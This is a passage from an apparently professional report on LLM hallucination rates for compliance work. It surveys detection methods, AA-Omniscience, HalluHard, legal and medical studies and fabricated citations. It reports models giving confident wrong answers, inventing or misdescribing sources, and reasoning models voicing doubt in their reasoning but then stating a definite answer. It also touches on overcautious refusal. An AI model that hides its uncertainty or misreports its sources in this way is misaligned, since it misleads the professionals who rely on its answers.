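Developers can train models to state their confidence more accurately. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues had models write a confidence figure q after each answer and subtracted (q − y)² from the reward, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.27 for writing 0.95 and 0.21, the lowest possible, for writing 0.70. In their experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while adding the penalty improved it without reducing accuracy.

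Readers judge whether an answer is right mostly by how it is written. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated how often a model was right when they read its standard explanations. Longer explanations raised their trust further, although the answers were no more accurate. Rewriting the explanations so that their wording reflected the model's internal confidence helped readers judge the answers more accurately. For compliance work, this means that a model's internal confidence is often useful but does not reach the person who signs.

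### Predicting errors from the model itself

The simplest way to tell whether a model is guessing is to ask it the same question more than once, because guesses tend to change between attempts. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai.

Longer answers need a more careful comparison, since the wording varies even when the facts do not. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) deal with this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their method samples several answers to one question and uses a language model to put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. It then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

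semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of the answers' probability that falls in group k. If ten answers all mean 30 days, however they are worded, the entropy is zero. If five mean 30 days, three mean 60 and two mean 90, it is 1.03.

Researchers usually score such methods by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for a version based only on wording.

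Probes do not need repeated sampling. A probe is a small classifier that takes the network's internal activations as input, and researchers train it on answers already marked right or wrong. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while the model was still writing. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, their probes reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. A firm can use probes on an open model it runs on its own machines, but not on a commercial chatbot, because customers cannot see the activations.

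Even at an AUROC of 0.90, a reviewer has a lot to check. If the doubt scores of right and wrong claims follow two bell curves of equal width, catching 95% of the errors means checking every claim above a fairly low score. At an AUROC of 0.90, that includes about 43% of the right claims. For the earlier memo of 40 claims, one of them false, the reviewer would check about 18 claims. At 12 minutes per check, this takes 3.6 hours instead of eight. At an AUROC of 0.79, it would be about 28 claims and 5.6 hours. In both cases, the reviewer would still miss the false claim one time in 20.

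All these methods are weakest against errors the model makes every time. If thousands of web pages repeat a notice period from a repealed statute, ten sampled answers will agree on it and the semantic entropy will be zero. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method is meant for arbitrary errors, not mistakes learned from bad data.

Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 answer twice, which gives a rough idea of how common repeated errors are. Comparing the two answers missed nearly a third of the errors, and a quarter of the answers that GPT-5 still gave were wrong. More samples would probably have caught some of the remaining errors, but not those that GPT-5 repeats every time. When Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 detection methods in 2026, the methods did worst on confident errors, which suggests that this weakness is common to such methods.

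Probes partly avoid this problem because they learn from labels of what is true rather than from disagreement between samples. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2024) reports cases where a model's activations favoured the right answer while the model consistently wrote a wrong one. It also reports that a probe trained on one kind of task often failed on another, so a probe trained on general trivia might be of little use on customs rulings. A probe also cannot be expected to detect a falsehood that the network has stored in the same way as a fact.

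### A test that rewards declining

A model that reliably declined to answer when it didn't know the answer would not need a detector. AA-Omniscience, the Artificial Analysis test behind the fourth denominator, measures how close models come to doing this.

Jackson and colleagues built the original set of 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in six fields: business, law, health, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions, removed ambiguous ones and kept those that were hard for leading models. One example is "Which 2020 Privy Council case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" The model under test has no documents or web search, and is told that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer.

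Another model grades the replies. When the question is the heating value of coal coke and the right answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong. A reply that professes ignorance but mentions two candidates counts as declining. The test therefore mostly measures unhedged errors, which is the definition that Kim and colleagues prefer. With c correct, p partly correct, i incorrect and a declined answers, the overall score is

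index = 100·(c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

In the same symbols, the hallucination rate defined earlier is i/(p + i + a). The index subtracts one point for each error, so under the penalty rule from the previous section, a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely right than wrong. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth among 36 models at the launch in November 2025, since only three scored above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

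In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1, removing questions that had become too easy or were already public, revising ambiguous or mistaken ones, and adding new ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The set is also smaller, at 3,000 questions according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Models scored two points lower on average on the new index, with a median drop of 0.6, so the test became slightly harder overall.

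The published rates for late 2026 vary widely. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November.

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Carbon's 4.2% is the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. The testing firm's own results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives the correct rate for Carbon, 11%, which is second-lowest after Argon's 4%. Argon also meets the 45% threshold, with about 48% of its answers correct, so the 4.2% is most likely Argon's rate misattributed to Carbon.

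### From the rate to the answers a user sees

As the comparison of GPT-5 with Claude 4.5 Haiku showed, the share of given answers that are wrong depends on accuracy as well as on the hallucination rate. If A is accuracy and h the hallucination rate, then, leaving aside partly correct answers,

share of given answers that are wrong = h(1 − A) / (A + h(1 − A))

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and gets half of the other 40 wrong, leaving the rest unanswered. It has then given 80 answers, and 25% of them are wrong. If it instead answers 50 correctly and gets only 4% of the other 50 wrong, it gives two wrong answers out of 52, or about 4%.

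The same arithmetic applies to the models in version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy of about 65% follows from its index of 48 and its rate of 50%. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model on the results page at the start of November, and its rate follows from its accuracy of 68% and its index of 46.

| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Given answers that are wrong |
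|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 18 | 50% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | about 69% | 24% |

For GPT-6.2 Astra, the 59% rate would make about 24% of answers wrong at an accuracy of 65%, and about 20% at 70%.

The hallucination rate alone is a poor guide to how many of a model's answers are wrong. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, a year older than Claude Opus 5.5, had 36% accuracy and an index of 4.8, which implies a hallucination rate of about 49%, almost the same as the newer model's. But about 46% of the answers it gave were wrong, against 21% for Opus 5.5. The newer model guesses about as readily when it lacks an answer, but it lacks the answer much less often.

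Buyers have reason for some caution about Argon's 4%, because the reported rate was nearly four times as high when the model came out at the end of September. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave a rate of 15% and an accuracy of 50% on the earlier version of the test, which means 13% of Argon's answers were wrong. Four weeks later its rate was 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's had barely changed, from 51% to 50%. Neither article explains the drop. The new questions may suit Argon unusually well, or Google may have changed the model.

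These percentages also do not carry over to a working compliance tool. The test uses questions that experts would find hard, and the models answer from memory alone. A tool with the right documents should do better, and routine questions are easier. But most questions have English-language sources, many from the United States and Britain, so the results are weaker evidence for a firm working under Polish tax law. Results also vary by field. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health, which is a reason to look at scores for the relevant field before the overall ranking.

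### The price of fewer errors

Cautious models answer fewer questions, and they skip some that a bolder model would have got right. Argon leaves half the questions unanswered, compared with fewer than a fifth for Claude Opus 5.5. But as models guess more, their additional answers are more often wrong. Per 100 questions, Carbon gives ten more right answers than Argon and about three more wrong ones, while Opus 5.5 gives seven more right answers than Carbon and 12 more wrong ones.

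Whether a compliance user should accept this trade-off depends on what happens to the answers afterwards. Suppose looking up an answer from scratch takes 12 minutes and checking one from the model takes three. Suppose too that checking catches every error, and that someone then has to look up the right answer.

If the office checks every answer, 100 questions take about 11 hours with Opus 5.5 and 13 hours with Argon. Opus 5.5 is faster because it answers more readily, and each additional right answer saves nine minutes while each wrong one wastes only three. Declining to answer has little value here because the office would have caught the error anyway.

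The comparison changes if the office checks nothing. Looking up Argon's 50 open questions takes ten hours and looking up the 18 from Opus 5.5 takes 3.6 hours, but Opus 5.5 leaves 17 errors in the file and Argon leaves two. The extra 6.4 hours prevent 15 errors, or about 26 minutes per error. An error in a regulatory filing can easily take longer than that to correct, so Argon, the more cautious model, is the better choice for unchecked or lightly checked work. Offices usually fall between these extremes, checking some items closely and others hardly at all.

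The comparison holds only if someone can find the missing answer. An analyst with a week to finish a report can look up 50 open questions. A pharmacist who needs a dose limit in the next minute may not be able to look it up, although a confident wrong figure would be worse than none. Declining is also less of a drawback when software can act on it, for example by searching the firm's own documents for each open question. Jackson and colleagues make this point about small models such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, which have relatively little knowledge but often decline, and could pass the questions they cannot answer to outside tools.

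A model can also decline too often. A model that refused every question about sanctions law would never give a wrong answer, but it would be useless to a sanctions team.

### Whether reasoning helps

Most leading models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The first large test of this found that it makes them worse at noticing when a question has no answer. That test, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), uses 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should not answer outright. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some leave out a necessary fact. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without giving the dog's weight.

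The researchers compared two open models trained to reason with versions of the same models without that training. Reasoning training reduced the rate of proper abstention by 24% on average, including in mathematics and science, where such training usually helps most. Giving the models more room to reason made them more accurate on answerable questions but generally made abstention worse. The models often invented the missing fact. They also sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite final answer, so a reader who saw only the answer would miss the doubt.

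In the same study, model size had almost no effect on abstention. A carefully written instruction improved it, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that instructions can solve the problem. Their automatic grader agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little, but a drop of 24% is too large to dismiss.

OpenAI reported in April 2025 that its reasoning model o3 hallucinated on 33% of questions in PersonQA, the company's internal test of facts about people. The smaller o4-mini hallucinated on 48%, and the earlier o1 on 16%. OpenAI noted that o3 made more claims overall, and therefore more correct claims as well as more incorrect ones.

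Later work makes reasoning look less harmful. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon and colleagues (2025) asked models to state how sure they were, and found reasoning models better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 comparisons. They attribute this to the reasoning models' habit of trying alternatives and revisiting earlier steps. This is consistent with *AbstentionBench*, since a model can give a reasonable confidence figure when asked and still answer a question it should decline.

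Current differences between models suggest that reasoning alone doesn't determine whether a model admits it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 4% for Argon at its highest reasoning setting and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini also both reason before answering, yet GPT-5-mini declined far more of the SimpleQA questions. Differences in what developers reward are a more plausible explanation than reasoning itself. *AbstentionBench* tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so its 24% figure is not an estimate for late-2026 models.

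### OpenAI's own figures for 2026

OpenAI's product announcements are more favourable than the 59% figure. In March 2026 the company reported that GPT-5.3 Instant, a fast model for everyday use, hallucinated less than its predecessors on questions from higher-stakes fields such as medicine, law and finance. The reduction was 26.8% with web search and 19.7% without it. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, the reductions were 22.5% with search and 9.6% without. The GPT-5.4 figures discussed earlier came out the same month.

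These are all relative reductions. A 26.8% cut could take an error rate from 10% to 7.3%, or from 1% to 0.73%, so a compliance officer also needs to know the starting rate. The higher-stakes comparison is more relevant to compliance work, and the difference between its results with search and from memory suggests that access to sources accounted for part of the improvement.

A model can make fewer false claims in ordinary use and still have a high hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. If it knows more and can search, it will make fewer errors in total, even if it still guesses at most of what it doesn't know. OpenAI's models have improved in this way. GPT-5 answered 39% of the original questions correctly at launch, and GPT-6 Astra answered 63% of them in September 2026. However, the hallucination rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra on the same version of the test.

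Rates of false claims and declined answers don't measure what a model leaves out. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper companion to GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a coding question-and-answer test because it was more likely to omit key facts. When an answer only omits a fact, a detector has no false claim to flag, and the model hasn't declined to answer. To find the omission, a reviewer has to know what a complete answer would contain.

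## Cited claims in law, medicine and finance

AA-Omniscience tests how well models answer from memory, but a firm that wants a legal memo or a tax opinion will usually connect the model to a legal database, web search or its own files, and ask for citations. For written professional work, premise 1 therefore depends on how often cited claims are wrong when the model has access to such sources.

### How retrieval works and where it fails

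Before anyone asks a question, software splits the firm's documents into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. A smaller model converts each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a user asks a question, the software converts it the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and adds them to the prompt with an instruction to answer from them and cite them. With web search, the model writes a query, a search engine returns links and short extracts, and the model opens some of the pages. In both cases, the model then writes the answer word by word, and nothing forces it to stay within the retrieved text.

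Suppose a bank employee asks how long to keep a customer's identity documents. The search may return a 2019 policy that the bank has since replaced, because old and new versions of a rule use nearly the same words and so have nearly the same embeddings. It may also return the current policy's general five-year rule but miss the ten-year exception two paragraphs later. Even if the search returns everything needed, the model may misreport it. For example, it may write that the five years start when the account opens, although under the policy they start when the customer relationship ends.

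In all three cases, the employee gets a confident error with a real citation. Small failure rates also compound across steps. If the search for the document, the search for the passage and the model's report of it are each right 95% of the time, about 86% of answers are right.

### A test that reads the sources

HalluHard, a benchmark released in February 2026 by Fan, Delsad and colleagues, checks whether cited sources exist and whether they support the claims. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and published research, and 200 on coding. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of legal research tools. The medical questions ask for exam-style answers based on official guidelines, such as those of NICE, the English body that advises on treatment. Half of the research questions are based on papers with more than 1,000 citations and half on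 papers with five to 30.

Each conversation has three turns. The model under test answers the opening question, then two follow-up questions generated by another model playing the user. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

An automatic judge then extracts individual claims with their citations and searches the web for each source. It can open full texts, including PDFs, and selects the most relevant passages, about 1,500 words in total, before judging the claim. A claim counts as hallucinated if it has a reference failure or a content failure. For example, one model claimed that the SimpleQA benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge. The claim failed on content because SimpleQA exists but requires answers that do not change over time.

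To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the three fields with citations and judged up to five claims per response, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per model and field. Because code seldom cites anything, they judged each coding response as a whole and counted it as hallucinated if it installed or imported something nonexistent or called a nonexistent function.

Fan and colleagues tested two of the strongest models with and without web search. The table gives the percentage of hallucinated claims or, for coding, hallucinated responses.

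| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Web search halved the average hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5, although that average combines rates per claim with a rate per response. Its rate fell by about two thirds in research and medicine but by only a quarter in law, where the rate for GPT-5.2-thinking rose by two points, which could be chance. Fan and colleagues do not explain why search helped so little in law. Many of the legal questions concern established American doctrine, so the models may have been able to cite the leading cases without search. Searches may also have returned summaries of judgments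 instead of the judgments themselves.

More reasoning helped GPT-5.2 more than search did. Without search, it hallucinated 46.4% of its legal claims when it did not reason before answering and 25.7% at its highest reasoning setting, which is lower than any result in the table's law row. But it did worse at its medium setting than at its low one. For Claude Opus 4.5, the reasoning setting made almost no difference.

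In law, research and medicine, the rates also rose during a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared in later turns, which is the snowballing described earlier.

### What search repaired

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report reference failures and content failures separately. With search, the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a reference failure fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share with a content failure fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2-thinking, reference failures fell from 28.1% to 6.4% and content failures from 73.8% to 51.6%.

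These categories overlap because a claim with an invented source usually fails on content too. Subtracting the reference failures from all hallucinated claims leaves those that cite a real source but misdescribe it.

| Research questions, % of claims | Source missing or misidentified | Real source misdescribed | All hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 29.6 |
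| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1 | 47.2 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 52.6 |

With search, GPT-5.2-thinking improved almost entirely because it invented fewer sources. It misdescribed real sources almost as often as it did without search. Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's misdescriptions, but they still made up three quarters of its remaining errors.

Fan and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results, so they may have described papers after seeing little more than the title and abstract. Second, Claude cited encyclopaedias and similar works far more often, while GPT more often cited research papers. Encyclopaedia articles are easier to find, open and summarise correctly, so Claude's lower rate may partly reflect easier sources. Such sources would be less helpful in compliance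 work, where an auditor will want a citation to the accounting standard itself.

### Why these rates overstate everyday errors

Fan and colleagues deliberately made HalluHard difficult because models were already scoring near the maximum on older tests. With web search, GPT-5-thinking answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, and about 3% of that benchmark's reference answers are probably wrong. On LongFact, which tests long answers about well-documented topics, GPT-5 models had a hallucination rate of about 1% even without browsing. Models of the same generation can therefore get about 1% of their claims wrong or most of them, depending on how obscure the subject is and how much detail the answer has to cite.

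HalluHard also counts a true claim as hallucinated if the cited source does not support it, as when a model gives the correct dose of a drug but cites a guideline that does not mention the dose. This is reasonable for compliance work, which needs claims supported by their sources, but it makes the hallucination rate higher than the share of false statements.

The judge makes mistakes too. On about 120 claims from research answers, it agreed with two human annotators on 97.0% of reference decisions and 87.9% of content decisions. A gap of a few points between models therefore means little, but a fall from 84.0% to 29.6% is far too large for the judge's errors to explain.

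The test is lenient in two respects. The judge examines only claims that come with a citation, so a false statement without one does not lower the score. Omissions don't lower it either, so a medical answer that left out a serious interaction between two drugs could still get a perfect score.

A routine question about a well-known statute is probably closer to the questions in LongFact, but HalluHard may be more representative of the obscure facts that make up much of a compliance file.

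### Legal research tools

The usual baseline for legal research is *Hallucination-Free?* by Magesh, Surani and colleagues, which first appeared in 2024 and was published in a journal in 2025. It tested commercial products that retrieve documents from their publishers' legal databases. Magesh and colleagues wrote 202 questions, including some with false premises and some about law that had recently changed, and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it.

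By this measure, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%. GPT-4, which had no legal database, hallucinated on 43%. Retrieval helped, but not enough to justify marketing linked citations as hallucination-free. Even if every link leads to a real case, that claim can mislead, because the case may not support the sentence that cites it.

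Of the two products with rates of 17%, Lexis+ AI was more useful. It answered 65% of the questions accurately. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers or none to more than 60% of the questions, so it answered at most 23% accurately. Even its full answers were less likely to be accurate than those from Lexis+ AI.

One error from Lexis+ AI shows how retrieval can fail in law. When asked about the standard for reviewing abortion restrictions, the tool gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. The case is real and the description was once correct, but the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022. A search for passages about the question will naturally return *Casey*, since thousands of documents discuss it. The judgment was written before it was overruled, so its text does not show that the case is no longer good law.

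HalluHard took 200 of its legal questions from this study, but its results do not show whether tools have improved. Magesh and colleagues graded whole answers, while Fan and colleagues graded individual claims and failed any unsupported detail. Responses in the sample their annotators checked contained about 12 claims each. If a third of the claims are hallucinated, almost every response of that length will contain at least one hallucination. A 33% rate per claim is therefore much worse than a 33% rate per answer, but most of the difference probably comes from the stricter grading.

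The newer study by Das and colleagues, used earlier to test the formula for faulty documents, allows a closer comparison. About a fifth of their best system's answers contained a hallucination, which is close to the rate for Lexis+ AI, although they failed an answer for a single unsupported claim.

Newer legal tools work as agents, in which the model plans its own steps, calls search tools and decides when it has enough material to answer. In *LexAgentHallu*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested such agents on 3,414 Chinese law tasks from existing benchmarks and recent judicial examinations. They combined models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with three ways of organising the work, and also tested three versions of a specialised legal agent. A judging model searched the full record of each run for 27 types of error. Nineteen are legal errors, such as citing a statute that does not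 exist, ignoring an exception or getting a deadline wrong. The other eight are errors in how the agent works, such as misreading a search result or forgetting an earlier instruction.

The best of the 18 combinations, Gemini 3.1 Pro with a simple loop of acting and observing, made at least one error in 89.0% of its runs. Every combination made a legal error in at least 87.5% of its runs.

These figures are a poor guide to how often an ordinary answer is wrong. Zhou and colleagues kept a closed question only if six other models had all failed it in all four of their attempts, which removed the easy questions. Each run could also fail in up to 27 ways, and an error counted even if it appeared in the agent's working but not in its final answer. Several of the error types are omissions, so the 89.0% includes confident errors other than hallucinations.

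On closed questions, an average of 68% of the runs that reached the right answer still contained at least one legal error. The share was at least 61% for every combination, and larger models did little better than smaller ones. Errors in the agents' conduct varied much more, from 7% to 85% of the correct runs, so better engineering can evidently reduce those. Errors in the reasoning may not matter to someone who only wants to know which court has jurisdiction, but they do matter to a lawyer who files that reasoning. A test that scores only final answers would not detect them.

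Zhou and colleagues also found that wrong deadlines and wrong routes of appeal appeared in the same run 2.8 times as often as chance would predict. A reviewer who finds a wrong deadline should therefore check the route of appeal next. Legal errors were also more common in procedural subjects than in theoretical ones, probably because procedure has more exact rules to get wrong. Agents made legal errors in about 95% of runs on criminal procedure and 65% of runs on jurisprudence.

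### When the model has the right document

Some professional work needs no search because the user gives the model the source, as when a doctor supplies a consultation transcript and asks for a note. Error rates in this kind of work are much lower, as Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues found in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (2025). They generated 450 notes from consultation transcripts, using 18 combinations of prompts and workflows, and clinicians compared the notes with the transcripts sentence by sentence.

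Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. The clinicians classed 84 of these as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. A typical note had 29 sentences, so if errors were independent, about 35% of notes would contain at least one hallucination.

The notes had 1,712 omissions, nine times as many as hallucinations. The omission rate, 3.45%, was only a little over twice the hallucination rate because it was calculated from a larger total, the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts. Of the omissions, 286 were major, so a major error was more than three times as likely to be an omission as a hallucination. A doctor who checks each sentence of a note against the transcript will find the invented statements but may never notice the missing ones.

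Better prompts reduced these errors. Asgari and colleagues report that their best workflows made fewer major errors than earlier studies had found in notes written by people. The overall error rate was measured across 18 set-ups, including poor ones, so it probably overstates how often a well-designed tool would make errors.

*FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023), an early finance benchmark, tests language models on questions about the public filings of American companies, such as a firm's capital spending in a particular year. People graded the answers to 150 of these questions. GPT-4-Turbo answered 19% correctly when it had to search a shared store of all the companies' filings, 50% when each filing had its own store, and 85% when it was given the relevant page.

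With the shared store, the model refused to answer 68% of the questions and answered 13% incorrectly. With the right page, it answered everything and got 15% wrong. Better retrieval therefore made the tool far more useful but did not reduce the number of wrong answers, because the model now attempted questions it had previously declined. Many of these questions require a calculation from several figures in a table, and even with the right page, a model can copy a figure from the wrong column or divide by the wrong total.

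Newer financial tools find their own sources. In *Finance Agent Benchmark*, Bigeard, Nashold and colleagues (2025) gave models web search and access to EDGAR, the US regulator's database of company filings. They asked 537 questions written by finance professionals, with tasks ranging from looking up a single figure to building a financial model. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 46.8% correct. Refusals and wrong numbers both count as failures, so the score shows how often an analyst would have to redo the work but not how often the tool would mislead her. It is also a poor estimate of what current models can do, because leading models have improved a great deal since o3.

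Hallucination rates depend heavily on the task, most clearly in medicine. Claude Opus 4.5 with search hallucinated 29.2% of its cited claims about medical guidelines, while older models hallucinated in about 1.5% of sentences when summarising a transcript. A hospital that has tested a model only on note-taking should not assume it will answer questions about guidelines as reliably.

### Invented references are becoming rare

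Newer models have improved most at citing sources that exist. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's citations were fabricated, compared with 18% of GPT-4's.

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated this test as part of a larger project at Stanford University. They retested each of 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line and estimated how much of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the effect remained.

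By this standard, 44% of the findings had expired, including the one about fabricated citations. Recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference when given the prompts from 2023. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on the study, Turner (2026) interprets the leading models' fabrication rates as at or near zero, but adds that any rate above zero is too high.

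Other results from 2026 seem to contradict this. For *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked four models to support 144 claims with references from memory. The researchers could confirm the existence of fewer than half of the 17,443 citations. Naboulsi found fabrication rates above 50% in open models after post-training. In HalluHard, Claude Opus 4.5 had a reference failure rate of 38.6%.

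Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-4o, from 2024, and Naboulsi tested open models. Claude Opus 4.5 is from late 2025, and the models that almost never invent references in the Stanford study are from the second half of 2026.

The questions also differ. A short literature review can rely on well-known works, which models recall best. HalluHard asks for detailed claims on narrow subjects, so a model without search may have no suitable work to recall. Zhao and colleagues also searched only Crossref and Semantic Scholar, so some of the citations they could not confirm may be real. A firm should rely on the Stanford result only if it uses a recent model, since Queen and Zou note that some models still fabricate citations and that a finding can stop being true of the overall trend while remaining strong in individual models.

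The number of invented references in published work has grown. Aaron Tay of Singapore Management University's library describes two audits from 2026. Zhao and colleagues (a different Zhao) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. Topaz and colleagues checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated ones, or about one in 24,000. Their count is probably low because they checked only references with an ID number from the PubMed index, which an invented reference may well lack.

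These audits count errors that remained after authors, reviewers and editors had all had a chance to catch them. The total depends on how many people use models for writing and how carefully they check, as well as on how often the models err, so it does not show that models have become worse. Most of the errors date from 2025 or before, so they come from older models. The audits do show that a low error rate can still produce many errors in published documents when millions of people use the tools.

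The same delay affects most of the evidence in this field. Turner points to a paper from April 2026 that draws conclusions about generative AI from tests of GPT-4o alone. Magesh and colleagues tested products from 2024, and HalluHard's first results cover models from 2025. Current tools probably do better on all of these tests.

However, Queen and Zou's results suggest that the improvement has been uneven. They class hallucination in niche domains as "weakened" rather than "expired", meaning more than a fifth of the original effect remains. HalluHard concentrates on these domains.

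### Real sources, misdescribed

As invented references become rarer, misdescriptions of real sources make up more of the remaining errors, and these are harder to catch. A checker can find an invented reference by searching for its title or case number. The two audits used software to do this, which let them cover around 100 million references each. To find a misdescription, someone has to read the source closely enough to know what it does not support.

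Caulfield, in *Differences in link hallucination and source comprehension across different large language models*, says that a citation severely misrepresented a real study of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The study began as a 14-month randomised trial comparing intensive medication, behavioural therapy, both together, and ordinary community care. Higher and more frequent doses of stimulants under medical supervision worked best. But most children in the community-care group were taking stimulants too, so the trial did not compare medication with no treatment. Someone who only confirms that the study exists, or reads a one-line summary of its result, could easily miss this.

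In Fan and colleagues' data, confirming that a source exists does little to establish that the claim citing it is accurate. Claude Opus 4.5 with search hallucinated 29.6% of its cited claims on research questions, and 24% of those whose source was real and correctly identified. For GPT-5.2-thinking with search, the figures are 53% and 49%. An office that checks only whether citations are real would therefore miss most of the errors.

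As invented references become rarer, reviewers also lose a useful warning sign. Suppose a reviewer looks up ten references in a draft. If 38.6% of references are bad, as for Claude Opus 4.5 without search, she will almost certainly find at least one bad reference and then distrust the whole draft. If 7.0% are bad, she has about a 52% chance of finding one. Nearly half the time, all ten will be genuine, and she may conclude that the draft is sound even though almost a quarter of its claims misdescribe their sources.

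Experts also disagree more about whether a source supports a claim. HalluHard's two annotators, who needed about ten hours for some 120 claims, agreed on content in 92.5% of cases. Reviewers at a law firm would probably disagree as well, since lawyers often argue about what a case stands for. Some misdescriptions are therefore matters of judgement, such as saying that a guideline "recommends" a treatment when its wording is "suggests".

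Misdescribing a real source may do less damage on average than inventing one. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing nonexistent cases because the fault is obvious and indefensible, whereas an overstated reading of a real case may look like ordinary advocacy. A real citation also gives the reviewer somewhere to start. If the tool quotes the sentence it relies on, software can confirm that the sentence appears in the source, and the reviewer can read the surrounding paragraph instead of the whole document. This would catch the error of counting five years from the opening of the account, because the policy's words would appear beside the claim. It would not reveal the ten-year exception two paragraphs later, or a later judgment that overruled the case.

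## Errors in generated code

Running code exposes many of its errors, whereas someone has to read a legal memo to find its mistakes. For software, premise 1 therefore depends less on how many errors a model makes than on how many get past the installer, the compiler and the tests.

### What exposes an error

Sometimes the model uses a package, function or argument that does not exist. The program then usually stops the first time anyone installs or runs it. Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *Importing Phantoms*, give the example of a developer who asks for Python code to store a password safely and receives this:

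```python
import securehashlib
securehashlib.secure_hash(password, rounds=10000)
```

If generated code begins by importing securehashlib, a package that does not exist, Python stops at the first line. Python reports an invented function only when it reaches the line that calls it, so an error in a year-end routine may not appear until 31 December. The compiler for a language such as Rust would reject the call before the program ran.

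Code can also use real names and do the wrong thing. Suppose a rule requires a bank to report any customer whose cash deposits in one day total 10,000 or more:

```python
def must_report(deposits):
    return sum(deposits) > 10_000

assert must_report([10_000])       # fails
```

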